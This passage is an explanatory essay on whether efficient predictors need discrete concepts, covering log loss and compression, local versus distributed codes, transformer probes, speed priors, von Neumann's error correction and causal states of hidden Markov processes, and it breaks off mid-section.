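# Does efficient prediction require discrete concepts, or can it run on distributed representations?

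## What a predictor stores, and four senses in which a concept can be discrete

A predictor is any system that assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, given what it has observed. Weather services, spam filters and the language models behind chatbots are predictors, and so are people, who also think in concepts such as bird, debt and temperature. Some researchers in AI, cognitive science and philosophy hold that any system that predicts well and efficiently must divide the world into separate, reusable concepts. Others point to neural networks, which predict very well using overlapping patterns of numbers in which it is hard to find a part that stands for any one thing.

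Suppose a predictor is given a picture of a bird in a garden and has to output the probability that the bird will fly off when someone opens the back door. One predictor stores a list of names with a probability for each: sparrow 0.9, duck 0.7, hen 0.1. It matches the picture to a name and looks up the probability. Another predictor stores no names. It turns the picture into three numbers and adds them. A sparrow becomes (0.5, 0.1, 0.3), a duck (0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and a hen (0.0, 0.1, 0.0), so the sums are also 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. You couldn't tell the two predictors apart from their forecasts alone.

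With three birds, both methods need few resources, and the choice between them hardly matters. The dispute is about large worlds and limited resources, where one method might work better than the other, or the best vector predictor might turn out to contain something like the list of names.

### Scoring a prediction

The usual score for a forecast is log loss, −log₂ q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits if the bird flies off and 3.32 bits if it stays. A good predictor has a low expected log loss, averaged over the true probabilities p. Since a code built from q can spend about −log₂ q(x) bits on the outcome x, the link between prediction and compression takes one line:

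expected code length ≈ Σ p(x) · (−log₂ q(x)) = expected log loss

The standard way to build such a code is arithmetic coding. At each step, it divides an interval of the number line among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, then keeps the share of the symbol that occurs. Likely text leaves a wide interval, which takes few binary digits to specify. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) gives a bound on the overhead of at most 2 bits for the whole message. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that arithmetic coding makes a language model's ordinary training objective a compression objective.

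Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because the world is partly random. The entropy of a quantity X, written H(X), is the expected log loss of a predictor whose probabilities are exactly right. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair choice among eight options has 3 bits. If a sparrow flies off nine times in ten, the entropy of whether it flies off is 0.47 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose that sparrows and hens visit the garden equally often, and that hens fly off one time in ten. The chance that a visiting bird will fly off is then one half, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the species leaves 0.47 bits, so species and flight share 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning whether the bird flew off also gives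 an average of 0.53 bits about its species.

None of these quantities depends on how a predictor represents its information. If two points in a thousand-dimensional space replace "sparrow" and "hen", the mutual information with flight is still 0.53 bits. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) reviews ten mathematical frameworks for concepts and finds that information theory's main limitation is that it is "largely agnostic" about how a system organises its concepts internally. A low log loss is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer names to vectors. Any such reason would have to come from the resources each requires.

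### What "efficient" can mean

The memory a predictor needs is easy to overlook. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia. It reduced the file to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But unpacking the file also requires the model, which adds 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and brings the total to 1,408.9% of the original size. Including the weights of a small network with 3.2 million of them raises its total only from 17.0% to 17.7%. Llama 2 is the best predictor of the three, but it has by far the largest total when the weights are included. One could instead count the short training program rather than the weights, provided that the receiver is willing to repeat the training.

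How much structure an observer can find in data also depends on computing time. A strong pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited time could find the key and then predict every digit, while an observer with a realistic amount of time does no better than guessing. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, conclude that the same data can be random for one observer and structured for another. They also discuss the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited time can run the rules, but one with limited time does better to learn the kinds of moving object that emerge on the grid and how they behave. In that example objects are useful only because time is limited, and an idealised method such as Solomonoff induction, which weights every possible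 program by its length, does not take computing time into account.

The third resource is training data, the examples a predictor needs before its probabilities are reasonably accurate. A method that sorts inputs into mutually exclusive groups can't make a forecast for a group that had no training examples. *Representation Learning* (2012) points out that such methods, which include clustering and decision trees, need parameters or examples in proportion to the number of groups.

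The last measure of efficiency is how much information a predictor has to read to answer one question. *Condensation*, an essay on Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, illustrates it with clerks at an information desk who fetch notebooks to answer visitors' questions. The measure counts only the amount of text in the fetched notebooks and ignores shelf space and the clerks' thinking.

Arguments about concepts often switch between these meanings of efficiency without saying so. When Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call overlapping codes efficient in *Distributed Representations*, they mean that the codes need few hardware units. In Eisenstat's theory, which favours information in separate pieces, efficiency means having to read little of it. Both can be right, because a code can need few units but a lot of reading, or the reverse.

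### Four senses of "discrete"

The word "concept" can refer to different kinds of things. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate thought, and not all of them are categories; length, for example, is also a concept. The old view that a concept is a definition, with a sharp line between what falls under it and what does not, has trouble explaining how people sort things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* reports that people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to identify apples as fruit. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, finds several kinds of mathematics behind the rival theories, including a hierarchy of definitions with distinct nodes and a smooth surface on which a face with glasses changes by small steps into a face without them.

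"Discrete" can refer to four properties of a concept. A concept is *discrete-valued* if it takes one of a countable set of separate values, as a chess piece is a rook or a bishop and nothing in between. It is *separable* if one can read or change it independently of everything else the predictor stores. It is *reusable* if the same stored form serves many different predictions. It is *localised* if it is stored in one identifiable unit or place.

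The first property needs its own name because a concept can have it and still vary continuously. Temperature is continuous, but a weather model can store it in one variable, change it alone, and use it to predict ice, ice cream sales and thermometer readings. The separate pieces of information in Eisenstat's theory can also be continuous. *Condensation* gives the example of repeated flips of a biased coin, which share one piece of information, the coin's bias, that can be any number between 0 and 1.

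A yes-or-no fact can also be spread across many units rather than stored in any one. For example, a predictor might have a thousand units whose levels vary independently for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. Whether a speaker is French shifts every unit by 0.1, up or down according to a fixed pattern for "yes" and in the opposite direction for "no". A guess based on a single unit is right 54% of the time. A guess based on the sum of all thousand, each multiplied by its sign in the pattern, is right 99.9% of the time, because the shifts total 100 while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to about 32. Adding or subtracting the pattern changes this fact without affecting any other fact whose pattern is perpendicular to it. The fact is therefore discrete-valued and separable, but not localised.

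A fact is harder to isolate if it is whether an even number of the thousand units are on. If the units are independent and each is on half the time, knowing the states of 999 doesn't help determine the answer. Flipping one unit changes the fact, but also changes whatever else that unit records.

The essay *condensation and relevance* treats these cases more or less as one. It contrasts information found at a glance, such as the minus sign in front of a number, with information spread over a whole neural vector. But the French speaker's pattern is spread out and still easy to isolate, although reading it requires looking at a thousand units instead of one.

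*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a perfect predictor can lack separability and reuse. It compares two networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, evolved the first network to draw a skull. The researchers trained the second by gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce error, until it drew the same skull. The bred network builds the left-right symmetry early and uses the same neurons for both halves. Changing one of its weights alters the height of the mouth but leaves the image recognisable as a skull. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, after twelve layers without it, and changing a weight distorts the image in ways that make no sense as changes to a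 face.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network fractured, a failure of reuse, because it stores one idea in several disconnected pieces. They also call it entangled, a failure of separability, because pieces that should be independent disturb each other. The contrast with the bred network held when they varied the weights in random directions, which suggests they had not missed the order by looking along the wrong axes. But they studied only one small image, and the trained network had as much capacity as the layered version of the bred one, so we can't tell whether less capacity would have forced it to represent the symmetry.

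They suspect the same fault in language models, but with weaker evidence. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, and got the same sum wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. Two separate adding mechanisms would explain this, as would a single mechanism that received misread numbers.

### Local and distributed codes

Hinton and colleagues distinguished local codes from distributed ones, and most of the later debate relies on that distinction. A local code gives each item its own unit, while a distributed code represents each item as a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in representing many items.

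Distributed codes are attractive because they can represent far more items than local codes with the same number of units. A set of n on-or-off units can distinguish n items if each item has its own unit, but 2ⁿ if any pattern can stand for an item. For twenty units, that is 20 items against 1,048,576. Codes in which only a few units are on at once can represent fewer items than that, but still far more than local codes. By the formula in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021), a thousand units with ten on at a time can represent about 2.6 × 10²³ objects, against 100 if each object has ten units to itself.

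The gain is less intuitive for continuous quantities. Suppose units must represent a point in six-dimensional space, such as the position and orientation of an edge. If each unit covers one small cell, a million units give only ten steps along each dimension. Hinton and colleagues show that units covering broad, overlapping zones locate the point more accurately, and that doubling the zones' radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, because each point then falls in many more zones and the combination of active units identifies it. This works only while few points are present at once.

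Although a distributed code can have 2ⁿ distinct patterns, a predictor cannot always attach any prediction to any pattern. In an example from the same chapter, units stand for letters in given positions, and a decision unit must fire for the words "wig" and "leg" but not for "weg" and "lig". A unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot do this. The two words contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words, so the combined total for each pair is the same. The words therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the non-words are both at or below it. Adding a unit for a combination of letters solves the problem, but makes the code more local.

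Uncertainty causes a second difficulty, which matters more here because a predictor is uncertain most of the time. *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024) compares writing numbers in binary with giving each number its own unit. Suppose a predictor is sure that a hidden number is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. Four units, one for each number from 0 to 3, can store these odds exactly as (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). In binary, the two candidates are 00 and 11, so each digit has a probability of one half of being 1. A predictor that thought 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally likely would store the same two probabilities. Forecasting from the digit probabilities alone would therefore give a log loss of 2 bits, compared with 1 bit using the separate units.

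Local codes have their own difficulty with new concepts, because the system must set aside a unit at some particular moment, whereas a distributed pattern can gradually split into two variants. Hinton and colleagues nevertheless saw distributed codes as a way to build symbolic schemes of knowledge out of neuron-like parts, not as a rival to those schemes.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Attention layers bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, while other layers work on one token's vector at a time. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer,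 the network uses the vector to score every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

A vector of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, the network's *activation space*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often treat it as a direction in this space. A network can represent more features than the space has dimensions if it tolerates some interference between them, which is called superposition.

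A *linear probe* is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. A researcher collects the vectors h for a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence as past tense or not, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the past tense and negative otherwise. The researcher then tests the probe on fresh sentences to check that the fit was not luck. If the probe works, a weighted sum is enough to read the property from the stream, which is half of what separability requires. To find out whether the network also uses the property, researchers push h along w and check whether the predictions change as they should. A probe can fail even when the property is present. It would easily pick up the French speaker's pattern, but it would do no better than chance at telling whether an even number of units is on, even though that fact is just as fully present in the thousand units.

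## The argument from limited time, memory and reliability to discrete concepts

A predictor with unlimited time and memory would have no need of concepts. The standard ideal of such a predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs whose output begins with the observations so far. A program p that is |p| bits long gets a weight of 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves the weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the total weight behind a string of observations x as

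M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next symbol is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs that print a 0 next.

Suppose only two programs fit the observations 0101010101. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 five times, then 1s forever. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the predicted probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program is ruled out and all further forecasts come from the longer one.

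Solomonoff induction is hard to beat by much. If a rival predictor is a 1,000-bit program, Solomonoff induction in effect includes it with a weight of about 2^(−1000), and so gives every sequence at least about 2^(−1000) times the probability that the rival gives. Its total log loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. But no computer can carry out the sum over programs, because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually print the next symbol or run forever without printing it.

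The weights depend only on each program's length and output, so two programs that both predict birds need not share any code. The essay *What program structures enable efficient induction?* points out that after one more observation, the shortest program that fits all the data may look nothing like the previous shortest one.

### Charging programs for their running time

Leonid Levin's search method takes running time into account. In phase i, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's time. Suppose a 10-bit program needs 2⁴⁰ steps (about a trillion) to print the observations, while a 20-bit program needs 2¹⁰ (about a thousand). The search completes the longer program in phase 30 and the shorter one only in phase 50. A program that needs t steps finishes in phase |p| + log₂ t, which is its length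 plus the logarithm of its running time.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior builds a similar trade-off into the weights. In *The New AI*, he describes it as resting on the fastest way to describe an object instead of the shortest. The total probability of all strings that no program can print within time t is at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues show that this prior gives a program a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor, and they propose a variant with a weight of 2^(−|p|)/t. The two programs then compare as follows:

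| | 10 bits, 2⁴⁰ steps | 20 bits, 2¹⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻²⁰ |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| The variant | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ |

The slow program leads by a factor of 1,024 in Solomonoff induction and trails by the same factor under Schmidhuber's prior.

The change makes predictions only slightly worse, provided that a computer can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. If a predictor that knows the true probabilities would make L wrong guesses on average, one that uses the variant would make at most 2D + 2√(LD) more, where D grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. In a deterministic world, L is zero, so the errors grow no faster than logarithmically. *Proof idea* argues for a comparable guarantee when only programs within fixed limits on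 time and memory are considered. These results constrain the length and running time of a good program, but not whether it has parts.

The speed priors also leave out most of the resources a real predictor uses. They penalize each hypothesis for its running time, but ignore the time the predictor takes to find it. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in exponential time and the variant in doubly exponential time, but neither in polynomial time. Neither prior accounts for working memory or the time needed to answer one particular question. After finding a good program, a plain Levin search keeps nothing from it for the next search. *Learning Libraries of Subroutines for Neurally–Guided Bayesian Program Induction* describes a method that instead collects useful program components in a library while training a neural network to search for programs built from them.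 The method's uses include editing text and fitting formulas to data.

### From shared computation to concepts

A library of components is already much closer to a stock of concepts, and some theorists think that limited resources will push any good predictor in this direction. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. There are too many possible situations to store a separate forecast for each.
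2. An affordable predictor must therefore use the same computation in many situations.
3. What it uses in many situations is a concept.
4. Concepts are discrete.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth holds a view of this kind. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on his work with David Lorell, describes it as the claim that agents good at predicting and steering the world will need a compact causal model of it, with concepts as the components. A toddler's concept of a ball, for instance, combines the facts that balls are roughly round and tend to bounce or roll. According to the essay, brains and neural networks are likely to contain something that could be translated into a tidy causal diagram, rather than the diagram itself.

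The arithmetic behind the first premise is correct. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The second premise holds too, although sharing helps only in a regular world. Twenty yes-or-no observations can combine into 1,048,576 situations, and a list with a yes-or-no forecast for each takes the same number of bits. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1,001 of the 2^1,048,576 possible lists. So in almost every conceivable world, a predictor could do no better than store the full list. Our world is evidently an exception, since people and networks predict it well with far less memory.

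A predictor can also be much shorter if it reuses parts that repeat. If a program uses the same 100-bit routine in ten places, ten copies take 1,000 bits, while one copy and ten 10-bit references to it take 200. Under Solomonoff's weighting, the version with the shared routine is 2⁸⁰⁰ times as probable.

But a predictor can share computation without having anything that we would ordinarily call a concept. Suppose it has learned that a bird flies off with probability 0.9 when the back door is 2 metres away and 0.1 when the door is 10 metres away. It draws a straight line between the two points and forecasts 0.7 at 4 metres and 0.5 at 6. It can make a forecast for any distance in between from the two stored points, without a category of "near" or "far". Convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, share weights on a larger scale by applying the same small grid of weights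 at every position in a picture. For a picture of a million pixels, a grid of nine weights replaces the nine million needed if each position had its own grid.

If everything that a predictor reuses counts as a concept, then the nine weights are a concept, perhaps that of an edge. But the third premise is then true by definition, and the fourth has no support, because the weights and their outputs vary continuously. The same applies to compact causal models. Wentworth and Lorell's favourite example of a good concept, the temperature of a gas, is a continuous quantity.

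### Why a short program can be a tangle

Scarce memory does not guarantee separable parts either. Requiring clean boundaries between a program's parts can't make the shortest program shorter, and may make it longer, because programs with such boundaries are a subset of all programs. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* compares a neural network to a zipped file, in which it is hard to find one item without unpacking the rest. Arithmetic coding has the same drawback, since changing an early digit of the message can garble everything after it. A tight memory limit therefore favours reuse up to a point, beyond which it can favour merging parts that a reader would want to keep apart. The need to retrieve information easily favours keeping parts separate, as in Eisenstat's theory of condensation.

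*What program structures enable efficient induction?* has a better argument for separable parts. A predictor has to keep revising its model, and when a modular program makes a wrong prediction, only a small part of it is likely to be wrong and need changing. Finding a 100-bit program by trial and error can take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, or about 10³⁰. If the program consists of ten 10-bit parts and one can test each part alone, 10,240 attempts are enough. But if the output is right only when all ten parts are right, one can't test them alone, and the search can again take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

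Neural networks also avoid the search, without modules. Gradient descent computes how a small change to each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights at once. This takes only a few times as much computation as making the prediction. But training on new material can disturb what the network learned before, so separable parts are useful when revision is frequent, though not necessary.

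The resulting networks might still have parts. *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical way to search for simple algorithms composed of parts, and cites networks in which researchers have found algorithm-like structures. But training does not always produce such algorithms. For example, the skull-drawing network of Kumar and colleagues reproduced its picture without using the symmetry of the face.

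There may be more than one good way to divide a modular model into parts. *What program structures enable efficient induction?* mentions fluid flow. One can record the motion at fixed points in space, where each region always has the same neighbours, or follow individual particles, whose neighbours change as they move. Both descriptions have loosely connected parts and use continuous quantities.

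Wentworth's position is more cautious than the four premises. According to *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, very little is known about how minds separate the properties of different concepts. Reality may determine the division, or each mind may make up its own. The essay also expects a clean probabilistic model to fit an agent better the more resources the agent has, and it attributes shortcuts and approximations to scarce resources. This is in tension with the idea that scarcity produces clean concepts.

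The argument from limited resources thus establishes reuse. It establishes separability only with an extra premise, such as that the predictor must often revise its model and has no other efficient way to do so. It gives no reason to think that a concept must take discrete values or occupy a single place.

### How errors accumulate, and how restoration stops them

The second argument, from unreliable parts, does lead to separate values. Suppose an analog memory stores the number 0.5 as a continuous quantity, such as a voltage, and each step of a computation adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it reaches 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000, when the memory is useless.

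Now suppose that a circuit rounds the value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 after every step. This corrects any error unless a single step shifts the value by more than 0.05, or five standard deviations, which happens about six times in ten million. The chance of any mistake in 10,000 steps is about 0.6%. The drawback is that the memory can no longer hold values between those multiples, such as 0.53.

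The classic treatment is John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics* (1956). It shows that separate values are no protection unless something also restores them. Consider a memory that holds a yes or a no and flips by mistake with probability ε in each cycle. If ρ₀ is the probability that it is right at the start, the probability ρₛ that it is right after s cycles follows

ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ · (ρ₀ − ½)

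If the memory starts out correct and ε = 0.01, it is correct only 57% of the time after 100 cycles. As Gács (1986) puts it, stored information decays and a computer has to maintain it actively.

Von Neumann's remedy was to keep three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the voting component itself fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

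η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

For ε below one sixth, repeated voting reduces the error to a stable level of about ε + 3ε², which is 1.03% when ε is 1%. For ε of one sixth or more, the error approaches one half, however accurate the copies were at the start. But each further step of the computation triples the number of components, so a 160-step computation would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶.

He therefore replaced each line of the machine with a bundle of N lines. A bundle signals yes when at least 93% of its lines are on, and no when at most 7% are. Between operations, a restoring stage takes the lines in random groups of three and passes on the majority value of each group. If a fraction α of the lines is on, about 3α² − 2α³ will be on afterwards, so 80% becomes 90%, then 97%, then 99.7%. For a version of the design that uses a different basic component, with a failure rate of 0.5%, the probability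 of a malfunction per operation is about 3% with 1,000 lines per bundle and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 10,000. The machine thus uses a distributed code to represent discrete values.

Von Neumann also considered letting the fraction of active lines stand for any number between 0 and 1. This makes arithmetic easy, because taking half the lines from each of two bundles gives the average of their values. It also lets fewer components carry more information. But each operation adds noise of about 1/√N, or nearly 1% with 20,000 lines, so after a moderate number of operations the result is mostly noise. He proposed restoring the fraction to one of several levels instead of two.

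Von Neumann doubted that brains follow the same plan. He estimated that a nervous system of 10¹³ components would need bundles of about 28,000 lines to go 10,000 years without a serious error, and that number did not seem impossible for neurons. But Warren McCulloch, in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, recalled that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Von Neumann also thought that analog methods might be enough in parts of the nervous system, since perhaps only about ten connections lie between the sense organs and the muscles.

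### What noisy analog networks can compute

Later theorems concern recurrent networks, which update an internal state as they read a string of symbols. Such a network recognises a set of strings if, for every string, its probability of correctly classifying the string as inside or outside the set exceeds one half by at least a fixed margin, which is the same for strings of every length.

Without noise, one unit could store an endless string in the digits of a single number. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that a noisy network with a bounded state can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. If the noise never exceeds a small enough limit, some such network can recognise each regular language.

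Gaussian noise has no maximum size, and it limits networks more severely. Maass and Sontag (1999), in *Analog Neural Nets with Gaussian or Other Common Noise Distribution Cannot Recognize Arbitrary Regular Languages*, proved that no network with such noise can detect whether a string begins with 0, although one can detect whether a string ends with 0. The conference version, *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, gives the exact class of languages these networks can recognize. Apart from a finite number of strings, membership in such a language depends only on the last r symbols, for some fixed r.

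The proof assumes that noise can carry the network from any state to any part of some common region. At each step, the noise therefore has a probability of at least c of erasing the difference between two histories. After r steps, at most (1 − c)ʳ of the difference remains, which eventually falls below the margin. With c = 0.001, at most about 0.005% remains after 10,000 steps.

The theorem allows any rule for updating the state, including one that rounds every value to 0 or 1, so it does not prove that networks need discrete values. Maass and Sontag note that Michael Rabin had already proved the corresponding result in 1963 for machines with discrete states, provided that any state can turn into any other by chance. The theorem also concerns strings of unlimited length, but if c is small enough, a network can remember the first symbol for as long as anyone is likely to need it.

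Maass and Sontag's positive result for feedforward networks, in which signals never return to an earlier unit, fits von Neumann's argument better. They implement a circuit of on-or-off units with analog units and multiply all its weights by a large factor. This pushes each analog unit close to one of its two extremes, where noise barely changes its output. If the signal is five times the standard deviation of the noise, the noise reverses it about three times in ten million. The method needs stronger signals but no extra units. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) point out that noisy analog hardware uses less energy and, for a given power budget, less time. A predictor that suppresses all its noise gives up some of that advantage, so efficiency can be a reason to tolerate noise.

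### Redundancy without discrete values

Averaging over many units also reduces noise, while letting the stored quantity vary continuously. If 10,000 units hold the same number, each with an independent error of 0.1, the error of their average is 0.001. Maass and Natschläger's *A Model for Fast Analog Computation Based on Unreliable Synapses* studies networks of this kind, in which pools of spiking neurons carry continuous quantities over unreliable connections.

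This is a good reply for short computations, but in long ones the errors still accumulate, only more slowly. If a single unit adds an error of 1 at each step, the average of n units adds 1/√n per step, and the accumulated error reaches √(T/n) after T steps. Keeping the final error at 0.05 takes 4 million units for 10,000 steps and 400 million for a million steps. In von Neumann's machine, by contrast, doubling the bundles from 10,000 to 20,000 lines allows about 300 million times as many operations at the same risk. Averaging and voting both assume that the units fail independently, and neither removes an error that all the units share.

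However, a restored value need not be a concept. A digital computer can store a temperature as 32 bits and restore each bit perfectly. The bits are discrete, but no single bit is a concept, and the temperature they encode is continuous for most practical purposes. The argument from noise therefore supports discrete physical states, but does little to show whether the concepts built on them are discrete-valued.

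Language models run on digital computers, which already protect every bit of their weights and vectors from noise, so the models don't need discrete concepts to cope with noisy hardware. Rounding still causes small errors, but within the network these can grow only over as many steps as there are layers. Any longer chain of computation has to pass through the text the model writes, which consists of tokens from a finite vocabulary.

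## Causal states: how much an optimal predictor must remember

A predictor that reads a long sequence doesn't have to keep all of it, only whatever still bears on the future. Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989, gives the exact amount. The central idea, as Shalizi and Moore explain in *What Is a Macrostate?*, is to group pasts by what they imply. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for the whole future:

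P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

Suppose a bird feeder is either occupied or empty, and each minute it stays as it was with probability 0.9. All records that end with the feeder occupied give the same forecasts for every later minute, and the same holds for all records that end with it empty. There are therefore only two causal states, however long the records are.

The causal states are the smallest memory that loses no predictive power. To see why, suppose that a predictor's memory R is the same after two different pasts. The predictor then makes the same forecast for both, and if the pasts belong to different causal states, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. An optimal predictor therefore needs a memory from which one could work out the causal state S, and the entropy of any such memory is

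H(R) = H(S) + H(R|S) ≥ H(S)

The lower limit, H(S), is the *statistical complexity* of the process. For the feeder it is 1 bit, because its two states are equally common. By the same calculation as for the sparrows and hens, the past shares only 0.53 bits with the future, so the predictor must store a full bit to gain about half a bit of information about the future. Shalizi and Moore show that a predictor can never store less information than it gains.

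A two-state memory is as discrete as possible, but the definition of causal states doesn't limit their number, and many simple processes have infinitely many.

### Updating a belief

A *hidden Markov model* has a hidden state that moves at random among a fixed set of values and emits a visible symbol at each step. A predictor given the model and the symbols, but not the hidden states, can keep a belief state η, which lists the probability of each hidden state. The model has a matrix T(x) for each symbol x, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

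The update follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of seeing x and ending in state j is the sum of ηᵢ · T(x)ᵢⱼ over all starting states i, which is the j-th entry of ηT(x). Adding up these entries gives the total probability of x, written ηT(x)1, where 1 is a column of ones. Dividing by the total gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

Many of the experiments use a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a version in which the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The new state then emits its own letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The matrix for A is

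| T(A) | to state 1 | to state 2 | to state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| from state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| from state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

where 0.765, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85.

Before the first letter, each state has a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next letter is B. Allowing for a possible change of state before it, the three probabilities become 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375. Multiplying them by each state's probability of emitting a B gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. These add up to 0.163, the probability the predictor had given to B. Dividing each product by this total gives the second belief in the table below.

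| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| A, B, A | 0.860 | 0.119 | 0.020 |

The order of the letters matters, since B followed by A would give the belief (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). The belief after A, B, A is close but not equal to the belief after a single A.

### Three hidden states and a continuum of beliefs

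Every belief about three states corresponds to a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. Each letter of Mess3 maps the triangle into a smaller region towards one corner, and the next letter maps that region into an even smaller one. There are 59,049 sequences of ten letters, and most lead to a distinct belief. As the sequences get longer, the points fill in a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever finer scales.

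Each of these beliefs is also a separate causal state. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659η₁, where η₁ is the probability of state 1, and the same formula holds for the other two letters. Two different beliefs therefore give different forecasts, and a predictor that merged them would sometimes be wrong.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, trace this result to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s. A process with a finite number of hidden states typically has uncountably many belief states. The exceptions include models in which the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. In most other cases, an optimal predictor needs a continuum of memory states even though the hidden states are discrete, and the statistical complexity is infinite.

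Small changes to Mess3 can remove the continuum. If the hidden state is equally likely to move to any of the three values, only the last letter matters and there are three beliefs. If every state emits the letters with equal probability, the letters give no information about the hidden state and there is only one belief. The number of beliefs can also overstate the memory a predictor needs. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state model that has uncountably many beliefs but produces only a series of fair coin tosses. All the beliefs give the same forecast, so the process has one causal state and predicting it requires no memory. Jurgens and Crutchfield add that such cases are rare and easy to detect.

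So predicting a discrete-valued world does not require a discrete-valued memory. The predictor still assigns probabilities to the three hidden states of Mess3. But the data don't uniquely determine those states, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences.

### The cost of a nearly optimal memory

No real predictor can store a point in a continuum exactly, so in practice it matters how much information an approximation loses. Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, measure this loss by the *predictive distortion* d, the part of the past's information about the future that the memory fails to keep. They divide the space of beliefs into small boxes with sides of length ε, and the predictor stores only which box its belief is in.

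The number of occupied boxes grows roughly as (1/ε)^dim₀. The exponent dim₀, the box-counting dimension, is 1 for a line, 2 for a filled triangle and often a fraction for a fractal. Nearby beliefs give similar forecasts, so the distortion shrinks at least about as fast as ε. For small d, this gives two upper bounds:

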